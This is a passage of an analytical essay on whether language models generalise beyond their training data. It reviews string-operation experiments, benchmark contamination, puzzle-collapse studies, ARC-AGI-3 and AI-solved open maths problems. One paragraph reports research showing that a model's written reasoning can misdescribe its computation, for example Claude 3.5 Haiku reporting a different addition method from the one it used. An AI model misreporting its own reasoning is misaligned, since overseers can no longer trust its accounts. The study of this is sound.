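Learning about causes also requires an intervention, or enough knowledge of how the data arose to make up for the lack of one. No amount of ordinary prediction can replace this. The intervention can be a trial reported in the training data, an experiment the model runs itself, or an action whose results the model learns from during training. A model that has only the hospital's table can't identify causes, and neither could a person with only that table.

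## Do models fail when a problem departs from their training data?

If premise 3 is right, models should fail on unfamiliar cases. Testing this requires knowing which cases are unfamiliar, but only the developers of commercial models know what those models were trained on. Some researchers avoid this problem by training networks on artificial data, so that they control what is new. Others give finished models altered versions of familiar problems, such as a school maths question with different numbers or a puzzle with extra pieces. Results from the first method are cleaner, but they come from simpler systems than the ones people use.

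### Two operations on strings of letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, report the most tightly controlled example of models failing on problems unlike their training data. They built an artificial environment, DataAlchemy, in which every problem is a string of letters and there are two basic operations. Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. A shift moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

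Each problem is a string and two tags that name the operations to apply. The network has to write the result of the first operation as its working, then give the final answer. For APPL with the tags "rotate, shift", the working is NCCY and the answer is CCYN. The researchers trained small networks on some sequences of operations and tested them on others. They counted a response as correct only if both the working and the answer matched exactly.

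| Degree of novelty | Example of training | Example of test | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sequence | rotate–rotate | rotate–rotate | 100% |
| New combination of known steps | rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 0.01% |
| One unknown step | rotate–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% |
| Only unknown steps | rotate–rotate | shift–shift | 0% |

The bottom two rows provide little evidence about premise 3, because a network trained only to rotate strings cannot learn what the shift tag means, and neither could a person with the same training. The second row is the real test, because the network's training included both operations, each as a first step and as a second step, but never two shifts in a row.

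Even the 0.01% of answers that were correct were right by luck. Rotating and shifting a string such as ANAN both give NANA, so a network that applies the wrong operation still gets the right answer. This is true of only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006%.

Scoring the working and the answer separately shows where the network went wrong. In one test, it had trained on every sequence except rotate–rotate. When given that sequence, it almost always got the answer wrong, even though its working was right every time. Given APPL, for example, it correctly wrote NCCY, but then followed the familiar rotate–shift pattern to CCYN instead of rotating again to return to APPL. The correct working overstates the network's success, because it covers only the first step, which the network had practised.

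The opposite also happened when networks trained only to rotate and then shift were asked to shift and then rotate. They got every answer right but all the working wrong, because they still rotated first. Rotation changes the letters and shifting moves them, so the order doesn't affect the result. Zhao and colleagues checked this explanation by adding a third operation, reversal, which turns APPL into LPPA. Shifting and then reversing APPL gives ALPP, but reversing and then shifting it gives PPAL, so the order matters. Networks trained on one of these orders and tested on the other got no answers right. Marking only the final answers in the first test would have wrongly suggested that the networks had generalised to the new order.

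Other small changes hurt performance similarly. Networks trained on four-letter strings got every problem with three or five letters wrong, and one answered a five-letter problem with four letters. Networks trained on two-step problems failed on one-step problems. Adding a meaningless symbol to a question also made performance worse.

But fine-tuning on only about 0.015% of the new cases restored performance. If that is a share of all four-letter strings, it comes to roughly 70 examples. Memorising 70 answers would have left hundreds of thousands of strings unsolved, so the network must have learned from those examples how to apply the new sequence to strings in general. Zhao and colleagues therefore understate the change when they regard fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the range of cases familiar to the network.

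The training data may explain both the failure and the quick repair. In the training data for the second row of the table, a first shift was always followed by a rotation, so training did not penalise the network for learning "after a first shift, rotate" instead of "do what the second tag says". Two operations allow only four sequences, and training on three of them does little to make a network learn a general method for combining steps. A few counterexamples are enough to rule out the wrong rule.

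### What the error bound allows

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem about how much worse a model can do on unfamiliar cases:

expected test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The loss on any one case lies between 0 and B, n is the number of training examples, and the inequality is supposed to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Δ is the total variation distance between the distributions of training and test cases. This is the largest difference, over all sets of possible cases, between the probability of drawing a case from the set in training and in testing. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common.

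This is an upper limit on how badly a model can do, so even a large Δ does not rule out a perfect score.

The limit also stops restricting anything once Δ reaches one half, because 2BΔ then equals B, the highest possible loss. In the letter experiments, the test sequences never occur in training, so Δ is 1 and the theorem allows any result from complete success to complete failure. The factor of 2 is unnecessary for a loss between 0 and B, but without it the limit would still be B when Δ is 1.

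The proof, which Zhao and colleagues give in an appendix, has a further problem. The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about how far the average of a random sample is likely to stray from the true average. The inequality applies to a function fixed before the sample is drawn, but training picks a function because it does well on the sample.

A network that memorised 10,000 training examples and got everything else wrong would have zero training loss. If we tested it on fresh cases from the same very large distribution, Δ would also be zero. With δ set at 0.05, the theorem would then put its expected loss at no more than about 1.2% of B, but its true loss would be close to B. The proof lacks the extra term that a valid bound for trained networks needs to account for the range of functions training could have produced.

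According to a second theorem in the appendix, success falls exponentially as novelty increases. But the theorem assumes that each unfamiliar element multiplies the chance of success by some factor below one, which is most of the conclusion. The case for a "mirage" therefore depends on the experiments.

### Does it happen in larger models?

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, a personal blog post, Sean Goedecke argues that those experiments can't support such a broad conclusion. Goedecke thinks a network of about 600,000 parameters (adjustable weights) is far too small to show what reasoning models do. Goedecke also argues that the task is computation, not reasoning. Each letter problem has one correct path, whereas a reasoning model often abandons one approach and tries another, typically after writing a word such as "Wait". Goedecke also objects that Zhao and colleagues never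 compared their networks with people.

The objection about size is the easiest to check. Zhao and colleagues trained networks of up to 3 billion parameters and saw much the same pattern. They then fine-tuned the existing language models Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (14 billion) on the letter task. Both scored 100% on familiar sequences. On new combinations of known steps, Llama scored 8.52% and Qwen 0.01%, and on problems further from the training data both scored almost zero. Both scored 100% on two-step problems and almost zero on problems with one step or three.

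So a lack of parameters doesn't explain the failure, but the fine-tuning might. Before fine-tuning, the models answered at random because they had no information about what the tags meant. Fine-tuning then ran for 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about three million examples counting repeats, all from a narrow set of sequences. This is good evidence that intensive training on a few patterns gives even a large model rigid habits. It doesn't show whether the same model would fail if somebody explained rotation and shifting in plain English, which is closer to how people use these systems.

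Goedecke's distinction between computation and reasoning is fair, but the result still matters. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. A model that processes insurance claims or converts units in a spreadsheet mostly has to follow an existing procedure.

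### The same procedure in another notation

A problem can also become unfamiliar when only its notation changes. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, using planning problems in which some steps can run at the same time. Suppose chopping vegetables takes 10 minutes, boiling water takes 15, and cooking, which needs both, takes 20. The shortest possible time is 35 minutes, not 45. To work this out, the solver must find which chain of dependent steps takes the most time.

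In one study, researchers wrote each problem in English, as a graph (a list of which steps lead to which), and as a computer program with its inputs. They trained models of between 1 and 8 billion parameters on one format and tested them on all three. Models trained on graphs or code did well on new problems in the same format but didn't reliably improve on the English ones. A model trained only on graphs answered the English versions by adding up all the times. It had learned a procedure for graphs but not how to recognise the same structure in a recipe written in English.

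Some of the skill carried over after further training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 40 steps on graphs and then 40 on English solved 78.2% of the English problems, against 69.8% for the same model after 80 steps on English alone. That matched GPT-4o, a much more capable model that had no special training for the task. Training on English first and graphs second gave only 43.1%. The model that started with graphs also did better on problems written in African American English, which was not in its training data, scoring 57.3% against 50.7%.

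Lin and colleagues left out larger models because those already did reasonably well without extra training. Their result, like those from the fine-tuned models in DataAlchemy, therefore shows what a model learns from narrow training. A model pretrained on recipes, graphs and programs together starts with an advantage.

### When the test is in the training data

A question that looks new may not be new to a model trained on much of the internet. Most public tests are online, and so are many of their answers. Researchers call it contamination when test questions, or close variants of them, get into training data. Developers may collect the test files along with everything else, or collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Fine-tuning sets sometimes include material from tests, and a developer can deliberately add the questions to raise a score.

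Contamination makes generalisation look better than it is because recalled answers count the same as worked-out ones. Let c be the share of questions that leaked, m the model's accuracy on those, and g its accuracy on new ones. Then:

score = c × m + (1 − c) × g

If 30% of a benchmark's questions leaked into the training data and a model has memorised all the answers, a model that solves 60% of new questions scores 72%. One that solves only 20% scores 44%, more than twice its accuracy on new questions. The leak raises the score by c × (m − g), where c is the share of questions that leaked, m is the model's accuracy on those questions and g is its accuracy on new ones. For the same c and m, the models that generalise worst therefore gain the most.

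In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tried to measure the problem on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They searched the web for 513 of its questions and, for 13.8% of them, found substantial matching text with the correct answer. They then had GPT-4o reword 100 questions to refer to things indirectly. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5% on the reworded versions. Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 68.8%, while GPT-4o's did not fall.

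These figures are rough. In the audit, DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored 29% on the original questions, barely better than guessing among four options, which suggests that something went wrong in the marking. Some reworded questions may also have been harder to understand. Reddy M and Karmakar also report signs of memorisation for 72.5% of questions, but many of those signs come from asking models to fill in a missing word, which language models are good at doing from context. More suspiciously, when the researchers hid one of the wrong answers, models reproduced it word for word 14.2% of the time.

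Contamination complicates premise 3 but doesn't directly support it. A leaked question shows only that the test measured the wrong thing, so researchers need new questions to find out how the model would do on a fair test.

### New numbers and irrelevant kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths questions, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, giving 5,000 questions that needed the same reasoning as the originals. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a remark that sounds relevant but isn't.

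The results for three of the 25 models, in per cent, show the range:

| | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The drop in the second column attracted a lot of attention, because a pupil who can solve a problem about 12 apples can usually solve the same problem about 15. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was higher than the typical score on the new versions, as we would expect from contamination. But most of the drops are small, and a score based on 100 questions can easily be three or four points off by chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not significant under the statistical test their critics prefer.

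Extra conditions badly hurt the small model's performance but did not hurt that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data. If this explained the decline and applied to language models in general, o1-preview's performance should have declined too.

The study's most convincing evidence comes from adding irrelevant remarks to questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. School maths problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so using every number is a shortcut based on a spurious cue. Models generally still made this kind of mistake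 after being shown eight solved versions of the same question without the remark.

Some of the questions are less clear-cut. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful reader might well wonder whether to exclude the donated ones. But the kiwi question has no such ambiguity to explain the models' errors. The study tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so its results are now historical, but they show both a real failure and how much it varied between models of the same period.

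### Puzzles that grow

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the same group's next study, caused a bigger argument. It began with a possible sign that models had trained on questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school mathematicians. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that it was easier, but models scored lower, perhaps because the 2024 questions had been online for longer.

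To avoid this problem, the researchers used puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. The rules were in the prompt, and a simulator checked each move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

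The study compared reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with standard versions of the same models, which do not write out long reasoning. The standard versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Past a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models started to fail at seven or eight discs. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight discs and none with nine.

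Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote out less of their reasoning, although they were well under their length limit. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, a model only had to carry it out, but it still failed at about the same problem size.

A small, steady error rate can make a model's success rate collapse as puzzles get longer, so a collapse doesn't prove that the model has reached the limit of its abilities. Suppose a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the solution. It would then solve 73% of five-disc puzzles, which take 31 moves, 28% of seven-disc puzzles, 8% of eight-disc puzzles and practically none with ten discs.

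However, a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, because the first mistake should then come at about the same point whatever the size of the puzzle. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve. The difference between puzzles is even harder to explain this way. Claude was nearly perfect on the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed an 11-move River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, typically going wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of the larger river puzzles. If so, familiarity predicted success better than length did, as we would expect from premise 3.

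### Output limits and impossible crossings

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply published within weeks, objects that the test confused solving a puzzle with writing out the solution. A puzzle with fifteen discs takes 32,767 moves, and a model may know the method without having room to list them all. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, the same kinds of models succeeded with very high accuracy in a preliminary test, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models knew the recursive method, but that method is one of the best-known examples in programming textbooks, so the result isn't evidence that they can handle new problems.

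The reply also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so Apple's study had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve discs. They argue that their main findings survive, and they are right on the evidence they give. The models collapsed at seven or eight discs, well within their output limits, and with eight discs the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. They failed River Crossing at three pairs, which is solvable. To test whether random choices were causing the errors, the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, and it collapsed slightly earlier.

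Researchers at Spain's national research council then repeated the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing tests, taking models through the puzzles a few steps at a time and having models work on them together (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). According to The Decoder, an AI news site, models still struggled badly as the puzzles grew, but the researchers blamed the design of the tasks and prompts as well as weak reasoning. The Decoder also reports that a team at Pfizer put more weight on the set-up, calling the collapse a problem of execution caused by making models work in text alone, without programming tools.

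Shojaee and colleagues compare a model using tools to a student asking to use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out what the student understands. This is a good reason to ban tools in a study of what a model can do by itself, but such a study is a poor guide to how a model with tools will perform at work. The models also could not follow a method they were given, which is more worrying for most users because a model may not notice when a task calls for a program.

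### Newer models

All the models in the Apple studies are now obsolete. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that the earlier results were "wrong" and came from a quirk of training. He said that OpenAI's models no longer have this problem from GPT-5.5 onwards, and that it would be interesting to revisit the results. There doesn't seem to be a published rerun of the Apple puzzles on GPT-5.5 or any later model. Bubeck has a stake in the answer, but his claim is specific and would be easy to test by running the same four puzzles, with the corrected river sizes and no tools, and measuring where accuracy falls.

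Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies planning at Arizona State University, would expect newer models to do better without being fundamentally different. He describes what Apple found as an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps of a procedure a model's training has prepared it to follow. More examples and better reward signals extend this limit, but he thinks the models are mostly still not learning the algorithm. A rerun could also help to test this. A model that had learned the algorithm should make few mistakes with any number of discs until it ran out of space, while one with a longer horizon would collapse again when there were more discs.

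The model that Bubeck names has also been tested on other unfamiliar problems. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined how two leading models played small video games without instructions. GPT-5.5 often described the right idea but failed to act on it. In a game based on reflection, it identified the mirror effect but kept considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had the opposite weakness. It settled on a theory quickly and acted on it persistently, even when the theory was wrong. In one game, its opening moves were clicks aimed at a progress timer that didn't exist.

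GPT-5.5 turned to one old game after another, much as the small networks used the nearest familiar pattern when given strings of letters. But GPT-5.5 had also found the right pattern and chose badly among several. ARC Prize was describing models from the spring of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra has since solved unfamiliar games of this sort by building explicit models of how they work, as Marcus conceded.

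The repair experiments in *ACED* are also evidence against a strict reading of premise 3. Their answers were assigned at random, so no model could have seen them in training, and a system confined to familiar patterns should not have solved as many problems as GPT-6 Astra did. Models did far better when the question named the relationship to check, so performance seems to depend on how much a task leaves open as well as how unfamiliar it is.

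## What do solved open problems and unfamiliar games show?

Most of the tests so far gave models altered versions of problems that people had already solved. Open problems are a harder test, because nobody has written down a solution for a model to copy. If premise 3 were true of current models, they would almost never solve an open problem.

### Problems that people had left open

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős knew of arrangements that do a little better, and conjectured that the number can grow only slightly faster than n. Most mathematicians believed it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the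 model found a counterexample with tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". Within weeks, people had improved the result, and four mathematicians had used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

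In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. OpenAI announced ten more results in August and results on 372 open problems in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis using internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), from early December, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. It counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

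Some problems listed as open have already been solved. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student, announced that a language model had solved Erdős Problem 333. A few hours later, someone pointed out that Erdős had published the answer himself in 1977. When a team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 conjectures listed as open, Gemini solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Finding old answers therefore explains some of the early reported successes. It is much less likely to explain solutions to famous problems, because specialists have been searching that literature for decades.

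Mathematicians have also chosen questions to avoid this difficulty. The First Proof challenge, in February 2026, consisted of ten research questions that were unlikely to be in any model's training data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that models solved more than half of them, with varying amounts of human help. For a second batch in June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers. Across four AI systems, seven of the ten problems got a passing grade, according to Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026).

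### A counterexample to check by hand

The Jacobian conjecture is a good case to examine because it is hard to prove or refute, but a counterexample is easy to check. It concerns polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from its derivatives. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map is reversible nearby, meaning that inputs close to that point all give different outputs. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible, and another polynomial map undoes it.

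With one variable, the determinant is the derivative. A polynomial whose derivative is a non-zero constant is a straight line such as 3x + 2, which is easy to undo. The map x² sends both 2 and −2 to 4, but its derivative, 2x, is not constant, so it is not a counterexample. Refuting the conjecture required a polynomial map with a constant, non-zero determinant that sends two different inputs to the same output.

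Fable's map has three variables. Writing u for 1 + xy, its outputs are:

- first output = u³z + y²u(1 + 3u)
- second output = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(1 + 3u)
- third output = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Three different inputs all give (−1/4, 0, 0):

| Input (x, y, z) | u | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | 1 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −1/2 | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
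| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −1/2 | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

The other condition is the determinant, which is −2 everywhere. Differentiating each output with respect to each variable gives nine results, which form the grid whose determinant is needed. Where x = 0, the calculation is easy to do on paper. The rows are (3yz + 7y³, 8y, 1), (3z + 12y², 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), which give −2 whatever y and z are. For other values of x the algebra is long, but any computer algebra program can confirm that everything except the −2 cancels. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also verifies the counterexample in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

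A blind search would have had little hope of finding this map. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have 360 coefficients between them, and keeping the determinant constant can require as many as 1,329 other coefficients to vanish at once. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, makes this argument on his blog, in What's new's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). (Tao's figures are 120 and 1,299, but the first covers only one of the three polynomials and the second is a slip.)

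Tao also explains the idea behind the map, which people worked out afterwards. Multiplying t − 1 by (t − 2)(t − 3) gives a cubic with roots 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying t − 2 by (t − 1)(t − 3), or t − 3 by (t − 1)(t − 2), gives the same cubic, so three different pairs of a linear and a quadratic polynomial have the same product. But a small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so anyone who knows roughly which pair they started with can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor. Multiplication can therefore be reversed near a known pair, but not overall. The difficult part is choosing a set of such pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that one choice works, but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

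There is a small sign that Fable's training data didn't contain the answer. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blog post published within days of the announcement, reports that its writer asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that there was no counterexample and that the conjecture remained open. It does remain open for two variables.

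### Games without instructions

Open problems are stated precisely, but the small games in ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 have no stated rules or goal, as Faisal (2026) explains in *ARC Prize 2026*. The player has to try the controls to find out what they do, work out which objects on the screen matter and what counts as winning, then plan how to win.

When ARC Prize launched the games in March 2026, people could solve all of them and leading AI models scored under 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard set-up. According to posts from ARC Prize that Marcus reproduces, Astra did better than people on 96% of the levels. In one game, it kept compact notes on the level, the direction a central hub was facing and the lengths of several moving parts, and it worked out what each control did. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up.

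It also scored 100%, using a harness adapted for OpenAI's models. A harness is the software around a model that determines what input the model receives and what it can carry forward from one step to the next. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The earlier Astra's score had also risen with OpenAI's harness, from 62.7% to 99.9%, which prompted Constantin (2026) to use the headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

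That headline goes too far. A harness can help a model use what it has discovered, but the model still has to discover it, and scores on ARC Prize's own set-ups rose from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months. The gap does imply that many of the remaining failures on the standard set-up don't come from an inability to work out the rules, since the same model can work them out when the surrounding software suits it. GPT-6 Astra similarly repaired more systems in *ACED* when the researchers showed it the full history of its experiments. The 70.3% figure is more relevant for someone using the model in software that nobody has tuned for it.

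The games had also become more familiar by November. Developers had had eight months to build similar games and train models on them, so a model might have learned how to approach a game with no instructions. It would still have had to learn the rules of each new game by playing. Knowing how to approach such games is a skill that transfers to new cases, and premise 3 implies that models can't have such a skill.

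### Retrieval and recombination

Subbarao Kambhampati, the planning researcher who coined "inference horizon", accepts that reasoning models achieve remarkable things but thinks people misunderstand how. His working hypothesis, he told Quanta Magazine, is that they perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a chain of thought works like mumbling to jog your memory. The words help by making a useful continuation more likely, even if they don't describe any reasoning.

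There is good evidence for distrusting the reasoning a model writes out. Kambhampati's group replaced correct chains of thought with wrong or irrelevant ones, and a model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could serve in place of a readable chain of thought. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of the steps written by open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to maths questions. But these experiments don't show that the models retrieved their answers, because a model can compute an answer and still describe the computation incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added 36 and 59 by one method and reported another.

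Quite recently, retrieval was a reasonable description of how some models did research mathematics. In early 2026, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told the research group Epoch AI that a model asked to prove something in algebraic geometry mostly searched the literature for the statement, or something close to it, and then took perhaps one or two further steps. Months later, Fable refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry, although the literature contained no counterexample. "Approximate retrieval" can cover this case only if it includes building an object that no document describes. Defined that broadly, the term only relabels whatever the model does and doesn't predict which problems it will fail on. Kambhampati could make it a real explanation by specifying how far from the training data retrieval can reach.

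A more informative account is that models recombine known techniques. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, an essay from August 2026, sorts most AI results into two groups: counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and new applications of known techniques. Counterexamples don't make up an unusually large share of AI results, as they should if models were mainly good at finding them. Among the top 300 problems in djbinder's ranking, counterexamples were a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that they were 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%.

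The evidence for the claim about known techniques is much stronger. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of one of the August results. He wrote that OpenAI's proof started where his paper left off and went further with tricks that specialists in other areas probably knew, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in two of the October solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

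The explanation that models recombine existing ideas tells us something about these successes, because it identifies where the ideas came from, and experts can check it against the proofs. But accepting it means giving up most of premise 3. The small networks in DataAlchemy failed exactly when they had to combine familiar steps in an unfamiliar order. If current models can take a construction from one field and make it work in another, they can do what those networks couldn't, on a far larger scale.

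Critics can still say that models don't invent new concepts. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, several mathematicians said that AI would not be good at "theory-building", meaning creating new definitions and frameworks. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then joined OpenAI, replied that people had earlier said the same about contest problems and research problems. Litt doubts that there is a sharp boundary, since a new technique is arguably a hundred old things put together. But most people whose judgement we trust at work have never built a mathematical theory, so this is a much higher standard than premise 3 sets.

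### Search, checkers and failed attempts

The software around the model may explain these successes. A program can generate many proof attempts and keep only those that pass an automatic check. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, works with Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Kambhampati and Melanie Mitchell both see combining a model with software of this kind as one reason the best systems work.

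This explains only part of the record. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the unit distance proof came from the model's own chain of thought, without Lean. After OpenAI announced the ten August results, Alpöge gave the same problems to Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access, and it solved five within a day. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the October results. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average. Leech and colleagues point out that this rules out a swarm of 10,000 agents.

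Even where there is a checker, it can only reject bad proposals, and something else has to produce a good one. With 1,329 conditions to meet, random proposals would practically never pass. The search account therefore doesn't explain the most interesting part, which is why the model's proposals are good enough to be worth checking.

People contributed too. The announcement of the Jacobian counterexample credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a survey from August 2026, warns that a generic prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the result. Epoch AI's *open problems*, which tracks such results, declined to credit AI with one solution because its authors couldn't separate their own reasoning from the model's. These are good reasons to share the credit in particular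 cases, but a model given a well-chosen question still has to find the answer.

Another deflationary account is that failures go unreported. OpenAI's Noam Brown said of the August results that the company had tried other major problems without success, but he didn't say how many. For the October results, the model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, or 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of those as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted. In May, a DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%.

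Hidden failures would seriously undermine a trading strategy like the one in Gary Smith's example, because its good record may be luck. But if every step of a proof follows, the theorem is true however many other attempts failed, so the failures can't turn these successes into coincidences. The failures do matter for estimating how often to expect success. A 6% success rate is remarkable for open problems, but it is far too low to justify believing the next attempt without checking it.

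Some failures depend on how people pose the question. Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make the problem sound easier. Texts that describe a problem as open rarely go on to solve it, so the model may have been following that pattern from its training data instead of using an ability it had.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

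According to Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could do very well on a set of analogy-like visual puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". For example, a puzzle's intended rule might be "remove the tallest shape", but the tallest shape in every example might also be red. A model that removes the red shape would get full marks as long as the tallest shape is red, but fail when it is blue.

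Unlike approximate retrieval, the shortcut account makes a definite prediction about when a model will fail, and it is a serious problem for any test that marks only the final answer. It doesn't easily explain the mathematical results. A shortcut could help a model guess that a conjecture is false, but the Jacobian counterexample had to satisfy the required conditions, and matching surface features would not be enough. Every step of a proof has to be valid. ARC-AGI-3 is an intermediate case. A false rule that works on one level may fail on the next, which makes shortcuts harder to sustain, but a high score doesn't rule them out.

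Mitchell wants models to be right for the right reasons "so you can trust these things", including where nobody can easily check the answer. Kambhampati says the best results come from mathematics and code because checking whether a program runs or a proof is correct gives developers a clear signal to train on. Marcus similarly expects Astra to do best where people can verify answers and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

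The same kind of system that writes the proofs also writes legal memos and business plans, and the mathematical results show that learning from data does not confine such a system to cases it has seen. But they give little indication of how often its legal memos will be right. The model has had less training that rewards correct answers in law, and there is no equivalent of Lean to reject bad memos. Even in mathematics, where OpenAI had chosen which results to publish, it withdrew three and repaired fourteen within days.

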